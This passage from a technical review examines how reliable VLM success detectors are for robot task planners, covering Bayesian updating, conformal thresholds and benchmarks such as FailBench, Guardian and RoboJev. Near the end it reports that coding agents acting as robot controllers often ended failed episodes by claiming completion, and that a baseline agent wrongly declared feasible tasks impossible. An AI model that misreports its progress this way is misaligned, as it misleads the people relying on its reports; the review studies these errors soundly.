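The household tasks gave the opposite result. The symbolic planner, with a VLM answering questions about the scene, solved 5% of them on average, while VLMs that chose their own actions solved 34%. On the block tasks, the planner solved 46% and the VLMs solved 9%. Household questions are more ambiguous, since an image often doesn't show clearly whether an object is within reach or next to another. Even the strongest models were less than 90% accurate on some of these questions, and GPT-5.2's overall accuracy was between 65% and 82%, depending on difficulty.

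This comparison shows that a planner built around a VLM's answers fails when those answers are poor, which seems to support keeping unreliable verdicts away from the planner. But the VLMs that chose their own actions also received feedback, through a note in their prompt from the simulator on whether each earlier action had failed, so we can't conclude that a robot in a real kitchen would do better with no verdicts at all. These VLMs also relied surprisingly little on what they could see. When the researchers gave InternVL3.5 38B a blank image, its average success on household tasks stayed at 24%.

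### How much testing is enough

If one wrong verdict ruins a run, the detector must be very reliable. For a 90% chance of a run without errors, it must be right 98.3% of the time when the run has six verdicts and 99.9% of the time when it has 120.

Showing that a detector meets such a standard takes a lot of data. Even if a detector got all 61 of PLanAR's action checks right, its error rate could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about one in four runs with six verdicts would contain an error. Running each model three times on the same 61 checks, as Guo, Mai and colleagues did, helps measure the model's consistency but adds no new situations. Establishing 98.3% accuracy would take about 170 checks without an error, and establishing the level needed for 120 verdicts would take about 3,400.

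Few laboratories will collect that much data for every task, and they do not need to for tasks that allow a second try. Knowing which kinds of verdict are wrong, and whether the same error recurs when the robot looks again, is more useful. If a detector misses three successes in ten at random, the robot will waste some attempts but usually finish. A detector that misses only one success in twenty, but always with transparent cups, has a far better average, yet it could keep a robot trying to pick up the same cup until someone intervenes.

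## The view that feedback should be treated as uncertain evidence

The third view is that the planner should keep a probability that each step is done and update it with every report, rather than accept every report as true or ignore all reports from an untested detector. The planner can then respond to one doubtful report of failure differently from three in a row.

### Updating the probability

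Bayes' rule gives the size of each change. It is easiest to apply to odds, the probability that the step is done divided by the probability that it is not. In the can-and-drawer example, the skill works 80% of the time, so the odds before any report are 4 to 1. A success report is three times as likely when the can is in the drawer (1 − b = 0.9) as when it is not (a = 0.3), so it multiplies the odds by 3. A failure report multiplies them by b / (1 − a) = 0.1 / 0.7, or one seventh.

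| Reports so far | Probability that the can is in the drawer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.800 |
| Success | 0.923 |
| Failure | 0.364 |
| Failure, then success | 0.632 |
| Failure, then failure | 0.075 |

After one failure report, there is more than one chance in three that the can is where it should be. This favours looking again over retrying immediately, provided that looking takes little time or effort and a needless retry takes more. In 100 attempts, failure reports lead to 22 retries, 8 of them needless. If the robot looks again and retries only after a second failure report, it makes about 11 retries, of which fewer than one is needless.

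On the second look, the detector wrongly reports success for about 4 of the 14 real failures. If needless retries do no harm, retrying at once leaves 91 cans in the drawer and looking first leaves 88. If a needless retry always knocks the can out, looking first leaves 87 and retrying at once leaves 83. A more careful planner would keep looking until the probability passed some limit, rather than moving on at 0.632. Two more success reports would bring it to 0.94.

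The figure of 0.075 also assumes that the two reports are independent, which is unlikely if the drawer front hides the can in both images. If the detector always repeats its first result, the probability stays at 0.364. If it repeats that result half the time and otherwise produces an independent one, the probability falls only to 0.27. A second image is therefore more informative when it is taken from a different camera position.

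The calculation needs values for p, a and b, so somebody still has to test the detector. Many systems avoid this testing by taking a probability from the VLM itself.

### Plans that work for several possible scenes

Azran, Navat and Keren (2026) tried this in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* on ViPlan's household tasks, where a symbolic planner had done badly when it treated a VLM's answers as facts. Their system, RoVLaP, sends the VLM one question for each fact, such as whether the cabinet is open, and allows the answers "yes", "no" and "unknown". To answer, a VLM assigns a probability to every possible next word, and RoVLaP uses those probabilities to score the fact. If "unknown" is the most probable answer, the score is 0.5. Otherwise, the score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and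 "no".

Each new image then updates the fact's probability by multiplying its current odds by the odds implied by the new score. A fact with a probability of 0.7 that scores 0.6 in the next image rises to 0.78, while a score of 0.5 changes nothing. This rule treats every image as independent evidence. Starting from 0.5, ten images that each score 0.6 raise the probability to 0.98, even if the robot took all ten from the same spot and the VLM made the same mistake in each.

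To choose actions, RoVLaP multiplies the probabilities of the separate facts to get a probability for each complete description of the scene. It discards descriptions that break the rules of the task, such as one object in two places. It then collects the most probable descriptions until their total probability reaches a limit the user sets. A conformant planner searches for one sequence of actions that works for every description collected. If no such plan exists, RoVLaP lowers the limit.

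In one task, the robot has to put a bowl in the sink, but the bowl is inside a closed cabinet. A VLM planning alone sent the robot straight to the bowl, which it could not reach. RoVLaP opened the cabinet first, which works whether or not the bowl is inside. In another, the robot has to put a book on a shelf, but the VLM mistakes a radio behind the gripper for the book and reports that the robot is already holding it. RoVLaP's plan tries to place the book, then goes to the book, grasps it and places it, so one of the two placements should succeed either way.

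RoVLaP replans when the probability of its set of scenes falls below the limit, when the next action might be impossible in one of those scenes, or when the plan ends without reaching the goal. Azran and colleagues chose these rules because a VLM's answers can change sharply from one image to the next, so a robot that replanned after every unexpected answer would replan constantly.

They compared three systems, all using GPT-4.1, after removing the information about hidden objects that ViPlan's simulator normally supplies.

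| Tasks | VLM chooses the actions | Answers treated as facts | Answers treated as probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 20.0% | 40.0% | 86.7% |
| Medium | 7.1% | 21.4% | 57.1% |
| Hard | 33.3% | 0% | 66.7% |

The percentages are consistent with 15 simple, 14 medium and 9 hard trials. If those counts are right, RoVLaP succeeded in 27 of 38 trials and the system that treated answers as facts succeeded in 9, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

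It is less clear how much of the gap comes from the probabilities. The two systems' first plans were valid equally often on medium tasks (50%) and on hard tasks (22%). RoVLaP's advantage on those tasks must have come later in the run, when it also carried information from one image to the next and used its own rules for replanning. On hard tasks it called its planner 1.9 times per trial, against 10.3 for the other system. The comparison did not include a system with yes-or-no answers and a good memory, which might have closed part of the gap.

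The results also cover only some of ViPlan's household tasks, because Azran and colleagues left out the task types on which the conformant planner sometimes ran without returning an answer. They attribute this to the third-party software and say they did not select tasks by outcome. Still, a robot that relied on this planner could have been left without a plan on those tasks.

The paper includes a proof that RoVLaP will eventually find a plan that works, provided that every fact comes into view often enough and the VLM is "weakly calibrated", meaning that in every image it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one, by at least some fixed margin. For facts in view, a VLM that met this condition would be right every time if the planner simply took the more probable answer, although Azran and colleagues describe the condition as weaker than requiring answers without errors.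 The proof therefore does not cover a VLM that mistakes the radio for a book in the gripper, which is the kind of error the system is meant to handle.

RoVLaP updates its probabilities from whatever the camera happens to show and leaves planned observation to future work. *Seeing is Believing* (2025) describes a planner that can choose actions to gather information, as the robot does when it looks into the drawer again before retrying. In simulated tasks, the planner was more efficient than naive or exhaustive strategies. The evidence from a real robot is limited to a demonstration.

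### Asking a person

A planner with an uncertain report can also ask someone. The early example is KnowLoop, which Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Uncertainty-based Failure Detection for Closed-Loop LLM Planners*, built with GPT-4 as the planner and a VLM as the success detector. They tried three ways of questioning the VLM after each step:

- The first prompt describes the expected result and asks whether the image matches it.
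- The second asks the VLM to analyse where the objects are before it answers the same question.
- The third never mentions success. It lists the steps of the plan and asks which should come next, and the system counts the last step as done if the VLM picks the one that follows it.

They also compared three measures of uncertainty. Token probability is the probability the VLM gives to its chosen answer. Entropy measures how evenly the VLM spreads its probability over the possible answers, and for a yes-or-no question it is highest at 50:50. Stated confidence is a percentage the VLM writes when the prompt asks for one.

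The test used 142 images from five tasks, 72 showing successes and 70 showing failures. The VLM was LLaVA, an open model, because GPT-4V's token probabilities were not available at the time. LLaVA was right 57.5% of the time with the first prompt, 66.0% with the second and 29.2% with the third. Answering "success" every time would have been right 51% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues then discarded LLaVA's most uncertain answers, a few more at a time, and averaged the accuracy of the remaining answers across these steps. With token probability, the average was 65% for the first prompt and 68% for the second, so the measure identified some of the bad answers. Entropy gave the same figures because both measures rank yes-or-no answers in the same order. Stated confidence gave 44% and 50%, worse than discarding nothing, and LLaVA often didn't give a usable percentage.

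The real robot arm used the first prompt with entropy. If the entropy was above 0.6, the robot asked a person whether the step had succeeded and assumed the reply was correct, though people sometimes answer wrongly. Without interference, the arm completed these tasks 70–80% of the time. When people moved objects or got in the way, it never succeeded in open-loop runs.

| Task | GPT-4V alone | LLaVA alone | LLaVA with a person | Checks referred to the person |
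|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a sponge on a notebook | 10% | 30% | 70% | 28% |
| Put a smartphone in a drawer | 20% | 50% | 80% | 32% |
| Open a drawer | 40% | 10% | 70% | 22% |

All the success rates are multiples of 10%, so there may have been only ten runs per task. The improvement over LLaVA alone is still large on the first and third tasks.

Filtering out uncertain answers cannot explain all of that improvement. On the drawer-opening task, LLaVA was right in 25.8% of its checks when it worked alone, and in 76% of the checks it kept in the runs with a person. Referring 22% of checks to a person could raise its accuracy on the rest from 25.8% to 33% at most, even if LLaVA would have got every referred check wrong. The robot must have faced easier checks in the runs with a person, perhaps because correct answers kept it out of situations that LLaVA repeatedly misjudged. A fairer test of the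 uncertainty measure would compare it with referring the same share of checks to a person at random, but Zheng and colleagues do not report one.

Detector errors also wasted more work in KnowLoop because the robot restarted the whole task after any reported failure, up to a maximum number of retries. In a six-step task where every step succeeds, a detector with b = 0.1 would trigger at least one needless restart 47% of the time.

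A rule based on uncertainty can question reports of success as well as failure. In the can-and-drawer example, a robot that asked a person about every failure report would ask 22 questions in 100 attempts and catch all 8 false failures, but it would miss the 6 false successes. KnowLoop's rule would refer a false success to a person if the VLM's probabilities were close to even, but it would still miss one that the VLM reported with confidence.

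### Thresholds set from successful runs

The limit of 0.6 comes with no guarantee, and Zheng and colleagues suggested conformal prediction as a better way to choose the limit. Conformal prediction uses past examples to set a limit that keeps the rate of one kind of error below a chosen level. Several groups have since applied it to detectors that monitor a robot as it moves and output a score that rises when a run seems to be going wrong.

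*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a simple version, which takes the highest score in each calibration run and sets the threshold so that 90% of those scores fall below it. The detector flags a new run as a failure once its score exceeds the threshold. *SAFE* (2025) uses a threshold that varies during the run and sets it from successful runs only. On average, no more than a chosen share of new successful runs should then trigger an alarm. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) gives a similar bound.

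This guarantee limits b, the false-failure rate, but not a, and a planner needs both to update a probability. Suppose the guarantee holds b at 0.1 and the skill works 80% of the time. If a is 0.3, a failure report lowers the probability of success from 0.8 to 0.364. If a is 0.9, meaning the detector misses nine failures in ten, the same report leaves the probability at 0.8.

Even the limit on b depends on the calibration runs being exchangeable with the new ones, which roughly means that both come from the same conditions. A new kitchen, camera position or task can break this assumption. *FailureSpot* (2026) sets its threshold on successful runs of familiar tasks and then tests the detector on unfamiliar ones, where the formal guarantee no longer applies. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out the correction for having a limited number of calibration runs, so it describes its error level as approximate.

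When the calibration set is small, one odd run can raise the threshold so far that the detector misses many real failures. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) used 20 successful runs and an error level of 5% for its tests on a real robot, so the standard formula sets the threshold at the highest of the 20 scores, and some of the methods in the study had this problem. The designer also has to choose the error level. *Foresight* (2026) used levels from 2% to 20% on different benchmarks, and at 20%, one successful run in five may set off an alarm.

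### Whether the scores can be trusted

The main objection to the third view is that a detector's answer and its confidence may both be wrong. Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so answers scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time. A planner that updates on badly calibrated scores can assign a very high probability to something false, and it will then have no reason to look again or ask anyone.

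Azran and Keren (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*. They corrected each VLM's raw scores with Platt scaling, which uses correct answers on a separate set of images to fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities. As in RoVLaP, they then collected the most probable descriptions of each scene until their combined probability reached 90%. If the probabilities were right, the set would contain the true description at least 90% of the time. The table shows how often it did in three simulated settings.

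| VLM | Blocks | Groceries | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93% | 81% | 84% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89% | 81% | 89% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 95% | 81% | 89% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44% | 86% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65% | 65% | 84% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81% | 69% | 88% |

Only two of the 18 results reach 90%, even after the correction. Most of the others fall short by about 10 points or less, but a few fall much further short. The larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one in every setting, so a designer could not have predicted these gaps from model size.

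One possible cause is that the method treats errors about different facts as independent, when bad lighting could make several answers wrong at once. Azran and Keren tested this by simulating shared errors. The sets grew to as much as 4.6 times the necessary size, but they still contained the true description 84–98% of the time, while the single best guess was right as little as 4% of the time. However, they gave the method correct probabilities for each separate fact. Shared errors therefore look less serious than wrong scores for single facts, which the test left out.

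The method remained useful for planning despite wrong scores. With GPT-4.1, planning from the single best guess reached the goal in 70.7% of grocery tasks, and planning for a set of scenes reached it in 80.0%. With Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 31.0% and 68.7%. Planning for a set did better with four of the six VLMs on groceries and with all six on blocks. The two exceptions were the smallest Gemma models, whose scores carried so little information about the groceries that both approaches succeeded in only about 10% of tasks.

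The gains persisted despite poor calibration because this planner used the probabilities almost entirely to rank the scenes. It looked for the largest set of most probable scenes that one plan could handle. Gemma 4 E2B had the worst result in the table, 44% on blocks, yet planning for a set raised its success on those tasks from 24.8% to 42.8%.

The rules about impossible scenes also helped. When Azran and Keren tested GPT-4.1 on blocks, success was about 32% with all the rules but 16.2% with only some of them, no better than the 16.7% from planning with the single best guess. That 16.7% is puzzling, because the best guess was exactly right in 79% of block scenes and planning from the true scene always worked. Something besides perception errors must have lowered the simpler planner's score, so the grocery results are better evidence for the method.

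Newer success detectors may supply better scores. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) presents an open VLM that gives a calibrated probability of success for a recorded attempt. Its balanced accuracy, the average of 1 − a and 1 − b, was 95.2% on 268 episodes not used in training, all from one model of robot arm. That figure measures how well the detector separates successes from failures. It does not establish that attempts scored 0.9 succeed 90% of the time, least of all on a different robot. If the error rates a and b were both 4.8%, a failure report would still be wrong 17% of the time for a skill that works 80% of the time.

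Calibration matters most when the planner decides whether to move on, stop or ask for help, because it makes each decision by comparing a probability with a fixed limit. Suppose a designer measured a = 0.3 in a bright laboratory, but the true value in a dim kitchen is 0.6. After two reports of success, the planner calculates a 1 in 37 chance that the can is missing from the drawer, when the true chance is 1 in 10.

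## How often success detectors are wrong

The detector in the can-and-drawer example misses 30% of failures and rejects 10% of successes. These hypothetical rates are fairly realistic. They give a balanced accuracy of 80%, compared with 77% for the best of the thirteen detectors in FailBench.

### FailBench's scores

Navasardyan and colleagues assembled FailBench from 2,197 recorded attempts, 54% of them failures. The recordings come from fourteen public sources, twelve with real robots and two simulated. Nearly three-quarters of the failures were unplanned and happened while a robot was acting by itself or a person was steering the arm. In most of the others, someone had staged the mistake or altered a successful recording. The researchers kept each source's labels but inspected about a quarter of the samples and replaced any whose label was wrong or ambiguous, so ordinary robot footage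 is probably harder to judge.

Each detector judged from the instruction and the recording whether the attempt had succeeded. The table gives some of the results, averaged over thirteen sources. A detector that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

| Detector | Type | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General-purpose VLM | 77% |
| Gemma 4 31B | General-purpose VLM | 75% |
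| GPT-4o | General-purpose VLM | 69% |
| Guardian | Trained to detect robot failures | 63% |
| RoboReward-8B | Trained to detect robot failures | 62% |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Trained for robot work in general | 61% |
| RoboFAC-7B | Trained to detect robot failures | 51% |

Balanced accuracy determines only the sum of the two error rates, a and b. Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy is 77%, so its error rates add up to 0.46. It might miss 40% of failures and reject 6% of successes, or the reverse. If both rates were 23% and the robot's skill worked 80% of the time, more than half of the detector's failure reports would be false.

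The fourteenth source, REFLECT, consists of 30 failures and no successes, so it measures the false-success rate directly. Gemini 3 Flash caught 12 of the failures in the main test and 17 in a later run with settings chosen for repeatability, for false-success rates of 60% and 43%. Gemma 4 31B did better, catching 22 and 19 in the same two runs. These rates are rough because they come from only 30 recordings, all staged in household kitchens.

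Scores also varied widely between sources. Gemini 3 Flash reached 90% on one set of staged failures but only 60% on REASSEMBLE, in which a person steers a robot arm through precise assembly work. All thirteen detectors averaged 52% on REASSEMBLE, barely better than chance. Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the variation to what a detector has to see. By their account, detectors do well when they only have to see which object moved, and badly when they have to see whether two things are touching or a peg is fully seated. This is plausible, but it remains an interpretation because they did not classify every recording by the evidence it requires.

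### The lean towards "success"

Navasardyan and colleagues also report that detectors tend to output "success" when the evidence is ambiguous. They base this mainly on reading Gemma 4 31B's written reasoning alongside recordings it misclassified.

In several cases, the model's reasoning included the right doubt, but its verdict did not reflect it. After a failed stacking attempt, the reasoning ended, "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another recording, the robot left a toy at the opening of a drawer. The reasoning included the question of whether the toy was in the drawer or just at the opening, but the model reported success without answering it.

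In other cases, the detector judged the approach instead of the outcome. It counted a bolt as inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. It also passed attempts that could not have succeeded, including one in which a bowl stayed upside down throughout the recording. Once it described an apple as clearly visible inside a bowl, although the robot had dropped it on the way and the bowl was empty in every later frame.

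More cameras did not always help. In one attempt to put grapes in a box, the gripper never closed. The grapes appeared to be between its jaws in one camera view, but the other two showed them still on the table. The model received all three views and reported that the grapes were in the gripper.

These cases show how a detector can go wrong, but not how often. The researchers inspected a small share of the errors without a fixed procedure, and they warn that "Nothing in this subsection is a statistically supported claim." They did measure the length of the model's reasoning, which averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones. They take this as a sign that more reasoning does not remove the bias. But the model may write more about hard cases, so these averages don't show whether reasoning for longer about the same recording would help.

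Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Agent*, describe a similar mistake by a VLM that steers a simulated robot and judges its own progress. The robot had to put a bowl on a plate. The VLM described the bowl as centred and supported, then released it. The next images showed the bowl towards the edge of the plate, but the VLM still described the placement as centred and complete, and the task failed. The system's library of written skills includes one for this job, with an instruction to recheck the bowl after opening the gripper and pick it up again if it is clearly off-centre.

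In another failed episode, the same system wrongly judged that the gripper's fingers were on either side of a box. This time the VLM detected the error as soon as the gripper closed on nothing. An empty gripper is much easier to see than a bowl slightly out of place. Zhang and colleagues examined only three failed episodes from a set of 200, so they provide examples of the problem but not an error rate.

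Some detectors lean towards reporting failure instead. RoboFAC-7B labels almost everything a failure. In PLanAR's sorting trials, GPT-5.2 typically reported an empty gripper when the robot was holding the object, a false failure. A designer therefore cannot assume which kind of error a new detector will make more often.

### Guardian's missed failures

Pacaud and colleagues report the two kinds of error separately for their detector, Guardian. It needed thousands of failures to learn from, but most robot datasets contain mainly successes, so the researchers automatically turned successes into failures.

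In simulation, they spoiled one step of a successful run. The gripper might fail to close, miss the object, pick up the wrong one, or leave the right one in the wrong place or state. They could not do this with recordings of real robots, and they considered image-editing models too unreliable to fake the result. Instead, they either changed the instruction so that it no longer matched the images, or replaced the final image with the first one so that nothing seemed to have happened. This produced more than 36,000 examples, about half of them failures. The failures include faulty plans as well as faulty steps.

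Guardian recognised 91% of successful steps and 76% of failed ones, so it mistook 9% of successes for failures (b) and 24% of failures for successes (a). It was more accurate on plans, accepting 92% of valid ones and rejecting 85% of faulty ones. The share of failed steps it caught depended heavily on the type of failure.

| What went wrong | Failures caught |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed in the scene | 96% |
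| The gripper missed while grasping or pushing | 89% |
| The gripper never closed | 86% |
| The robot handled the wrong object | 85% |
| The right object ended in the wrong place or state | 61% |

Guardian misses almost four in ten of the errors in the last row. In these cases the robot has moved the correct object and finished the action, so the final image looks much as it should. A can resting on the rim of the drawer and the off-centre bowl would both be errors of this kind.

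Pacaud and colleagues also had a person check 300 of Guardian's written explanations. In 68% to 93% of Guardian's errors, depending on the test set, the first mistake was in its description of the images, not in the reasoning that followed. Better reasoning would not have prevented most of those errors, because Guardian was reasoning from a false description. Gemma's mistake about the toy and the drawer was different, because Gemma had identified what was uncertain.

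The rates of 24% and 9% are probably optimistic for a new robot. They cover 2,293 examples of executed steps from four test sets, and 2,000 of these came from the same failure-generating process as the training data, with new tasks or surroundings but the same kinds of failure. In FailBench, Guardian's balanced accuracy was 74% and 85% on the two sources that Pacaud and colleagues had created, close to their published figures, but it averaged 60% on the other eleven two-class sources. The general-purpose VLM they had trained Guardian from averaged 64% on those eleven.

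All five specialised failure detectors in FailBench scored below the general-purpose models they were trained from, two of them by less than a point. Navasardyan and colleagues tested each detector and its original model with the same prompts and images, so the extra training is the likely cause. A detector can learn to recognise traces of one method of producing failures and then miss failures that lack them.

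Guardian was clearly useful, though, on a robot in conditions close to those of its own tests. Pacaud and colleagues ran three tasks on a real arm, 20 times each without interference and 20 times each while a person moved or swapped objects. The table shows totals across the three tasks.

| Condition | No detector | Original VLM as detector | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 34 of 60 | 28 of 60 | 44 of 60 |
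| A person interferes | 9 of 60 | 25 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

On FailBench's recordings from the same type of arm, the original VLM had a balanced accuracy of 58% and Guardian had 74%. The original VLM helped when a person was causing failures and may have done harm when nobody was, though a drop from 34 to 28 could be chance. Guardian helped in both conditions, but some of its benefit came from checking plans and explaining failures to the planner rather than from its verdicts on individual steps.

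### RoboJev on familiar and unfamiliar robots

RoboJev's balanced accuracy of 95.2% is much higher than any of the averages in FailBench. Chen trained the model on about 52,600 recorded attempts. Its input is the instruction, ten images from the main camera, and the last image from any other cameras. Chen tested it on a low-cost arm called the SO-101 and on recordings from laboratories and robots that were not in its robot training data.

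| Detector | SO-101 (268 attempts, 59% failures) | Unseen laboratories and robots (459 attempts, 43% failures) |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| RoboJev's starting model | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

On the SO-101, Chen's training raised the score by about 7 points over the starting model, which was given the same images. The training data included recordings of the same physical set-up from different sessions. On the other laboratories' recordings, RoboJev scored about a point below its starting model. This matches FailBench, where training improved a detector in conditions similar to its training data but not elsewhere.

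GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are newer than FailBench's best model, which dates from 2025, but all three still scored below 80% on unfamiliar robots. They received only four images per attempt, so the table may understate how well they could do with RoboJev's images. However, four images were enough to score above 90% on the SO-101.

RoboJev's robot training did not include two of the SO-101 tasks, unclipping a cable and putting a ring on a peg. On the 80 attempts at these tasks, half of them failures, RoboJev scored 92.5%, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 96.3%, a difference of about three attempts. A general-purpose model may therefore be at least as good a choice for a new task on a familiar arm.

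RoboJev's probabilities were also less reliable on unfamiliar robots, where they differed from the actual success rate by about 15 percentage points on average, compared with about 3 on the SO-101. It often gave successful attempts too low a probability, so a planner using it on a new robot would probably receive many false reports of failure. Navasardyan and colleagues describe the opposite bias. Chen reports balanced accuracy but not a and b, so the paper does not show how large the imbalance is.

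RoboJev is also very new, and the only evidence for it is a preprint by one independent researcher, who had looked at the test sets while developing the model. Some of the training labels came from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, two of the models it was compared with. But Chen released the model and more than 20,000 individual predictions, so others can check the scores. The weaker result on unfamiliar robots is the more convincing of the two, because it goes against the model's selling point and agrees with FailBench.

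### Developers' own figures

Companies that sell planning models for robots also test success detection. Google DeepMind (2026) published a chart in April in which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 outperformed both its predecessor and Gemini 3 Flash. The result is self-reported, and FailBench did not include Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. Google DeepMind used different examples to test detection with one camera and with several, so the two scores do not show how much extra cameras help. Tech Trends, a technology blog, gives 84% for the test with several cameras, but that figure needs caution because it is second-hand.

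Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, from July 2026, claims that the newer model has the highest accuracy in detecting success from both images and video. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, states that the model "Knows when a task is complete." Both claims are also self-reported. To use them, a designer would need the values of a and b and the share and kinds of failures in the tests.

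### Why scores do not carry over

Navasardyan and colleagues' FailBench and Chen's test both include recordings from the ArmnetBench and Robometer collections. On the ArmnetBench recordings, Gemini 3 Flash scored 71% in FailBench and GPT-6 Astra scored 93% in Chen's test. On the Robometer recordings, Gemini 3 Flash scored 83% and GPT-6 Astra 78%. GPT-6 Astra is the newer model but led on only one collection, which suggests that it isn't simply better.

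The selection of recordings probably explains part of this. Navasardyan and colleagues kept only the ArmnetBench attempts by the most successful of seven robot controllers, and that controller's failures may have been closer to success. They also removed partial successes, duplicate wrist-camera recordings and all recordings from a rig with a moving camera from Robometer, then sampled 120 of the remaining 257 clips. Chen scored 459 clips. The two tests had no models in common, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the selection, but it does show that a score means little without a description of the test set.

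#### The camera view

A detector can assess only what the camera shows. In Pacaud and colleagues' experiments, a version of Guardian that received images from a single camera classified 72% of executed steps correctly, on average across their test sets. With several cameras, its accuracy was 83% when it received each image separately, but only 74% when they combined the images into one grid. The same detector and cameras can therefore produce quite different error rates depending on how the robot's software passes on the images.

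The part of an image that shows whether an attempt worked may also be tiny. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash mark that part, then cropped the images from fixed cameras to it before asking for a verdict. Average balanced accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.7%. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 right ones wrong. The gain was largest, at almost 11 points, in a simulated source with a wide view of the workspace, while two other sources lost 4 points or more. A majority vote among the three strongest detectors gained about 2 points, at roughly three times the cost of using one.

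#### What counts as success

The sources in FailBench define failure in different ways. In one, an episode fails if any frame contains an anomaly. In another, 61 of the 67 failures are attempts that ran out of time. A third rates attempts from 0 to 9, and Navasardyan and colleagues counted a rating of 2 or higher as a success. A detector could therefore describe the final scene correctly and still contradict the label.

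Many test sets also leave out the cases that people find hard. FailBench excludes attempts that ArmnetBench's operators had rated "suboptimal". Chen collected 200 videos from robot hobbyists and researchers, and the person who labelled them could not tell in 65 of them whether the robot had succeeded. RoboJev was right about 93.3% of the other 135, of which 56% were failures. That accuracy figure excludes the 65 unclear videos, but a working robot also has to act after attempts like those.

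A stricter definition of success can remove some of the ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues' system learned to turn on a stove from one demonstration, and the first draft of its written skill counted a turned knob as success. The model that wrote the draft then reviewed it in a separate role and rejected that test. The final version required a visible sign that the burner was on, so the system could correctly report failure if the knob turned but the burner didn't light.

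#### The mix of failures

Ordinary accuracy depends on the share of failures in the test. For example, RoboFAC-7B's developers reported an accuracy of 80.6% on a test in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. A detector that always answered "failure" would have scored 79.7%. Navasardyan and colleagues tested RoboFAC-7B on 30 failures and 30 successes from the same collection. It labelled all 30 failures correctly (a = 0) but also labelled 28 of the successes as failures (b = 93%), for a balanced accuracy of 53%. When they applied the same error rates to the original mix, they got an accuracy of 81.1%, which is 0.5 percentage points above the published figure.

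Balanced accuracy solves this problem, but it still depends on the kinds of failure in the test. Guardian's false-success rate would be 4% if every failure left the scene unchanged, and 39% if every failure were a misplaced object. Its false-failure rate would be the same in both tests.

Some tests deliberately focus on hard cases. Bedi's comparison of joint data with camera images used two simulated sets of 500 attempts that the robot had logged as successes, although 47.6% of one set and 31.8% of the other had failed. The robot's own check had already filtered out the failures it could detect, so error rates on these sets should be higher than on a random sample of attempts.

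#### Still images and video

A final image can be enough to show whether a can is in the drawer, but it may not show that the robot spilled it on the way. When Chen tested RoboJev on unfamiliar robots with only the last image from each camera, the probability that it would score a random success above a random failure fell from 89% to 78%. Google says it moved its detector from still images to raw video to catch spills, slips and misalignments while the robot is still working.

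Success detectors given video are not always more accurate than those given still images. Gemini 3 Flash scored 84% on one FailBench source with only the first and last images from three cameras, and 71% on ArmnetBench with full video from three cameras. The FailBench source contains simple tasks such as picking up and placing objects on a table, while ArmnetBench includes stacking, insertion and folding.

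## Whether false successes or false failures do more harm

Designers should work harder to avoid whichever error does more harm once the planner acts on it. In the available tests, that was mostly the false success, but the robot had spare time and objects that could survive a second attempt.

### What follows each error

After a false success, the planner continues as if the step had worked. *MobiAgent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated robot that picks up cans and throws them away. A VLM acting as success detector accepted the step "move to the can" while the robot was still slightly out of reach. The next skill, picking up the can, could not work from there, and the robot kept trying until it ran out of retries. The detector could correctly report that the pick-up had failed, but the fault lay in the previous step, which it had already accepted. This system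 makes a new plan after repeated failures, so the robot can still recover.

Liu and colleagues report that their detector produced fewer false successes than false failures, but that the false successes were "significantly more costly" because they affected every later step. They give no counts for either error. When they removed the detector, average success on four household tasks fell from 65% to 10%. This shows how much the system needed feedback, but not which error does more harm.

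A false success on the last step of a task ends the run, so no later step can expose it. *RUIBench* (2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, as robot controllers on 30 tasks. Of the episodes that failed, 82.1% with Claude Code and 70.9% with Codex ended in a claim that the task was complete. In *RoboARCade* (2026), when agents switched from one single-object subtask to another, they left the first undone in 32% to 75% of cases across six combinations of model and set-up. They may have postponed some of these subtasks deliberately. In both studies the agent judged its own progress, so the figures combine errors of perception and reasoning.

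False failures waste attempts, put finished work at risk, and could make a planner give up on a task it can do. *Skeptic* (2026) describes this last outcome in agents that learn robot skills by trial and error. A baseline system called ASPIRE claimed that an average of 21 tasks per campaign were impossible. An average of 19.5 of those claims were false, since some tested configuration reached 80% success on the same task. The agents may have misdiagnosed real failures, so the figure does not measure false failure reports, but a series of such reports could lead a planner to the same wrong conclusion.

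### Google DeepMind's corruption test

Hu and colleagues made the most direct comparison by adding each kind of error to a working detector. They first compared their three rules for returning control from the VLA to the planner, using the detector that had contact information from the simulator. Each figure below is an average over five tasks with 200 trials each.

| Rule for returning control | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks |
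|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-second timer | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Planner's own estimate | 72.2% | 43.5% | 72.3% |
| Success detector | 74.7% | 57.4% | 80.9% |

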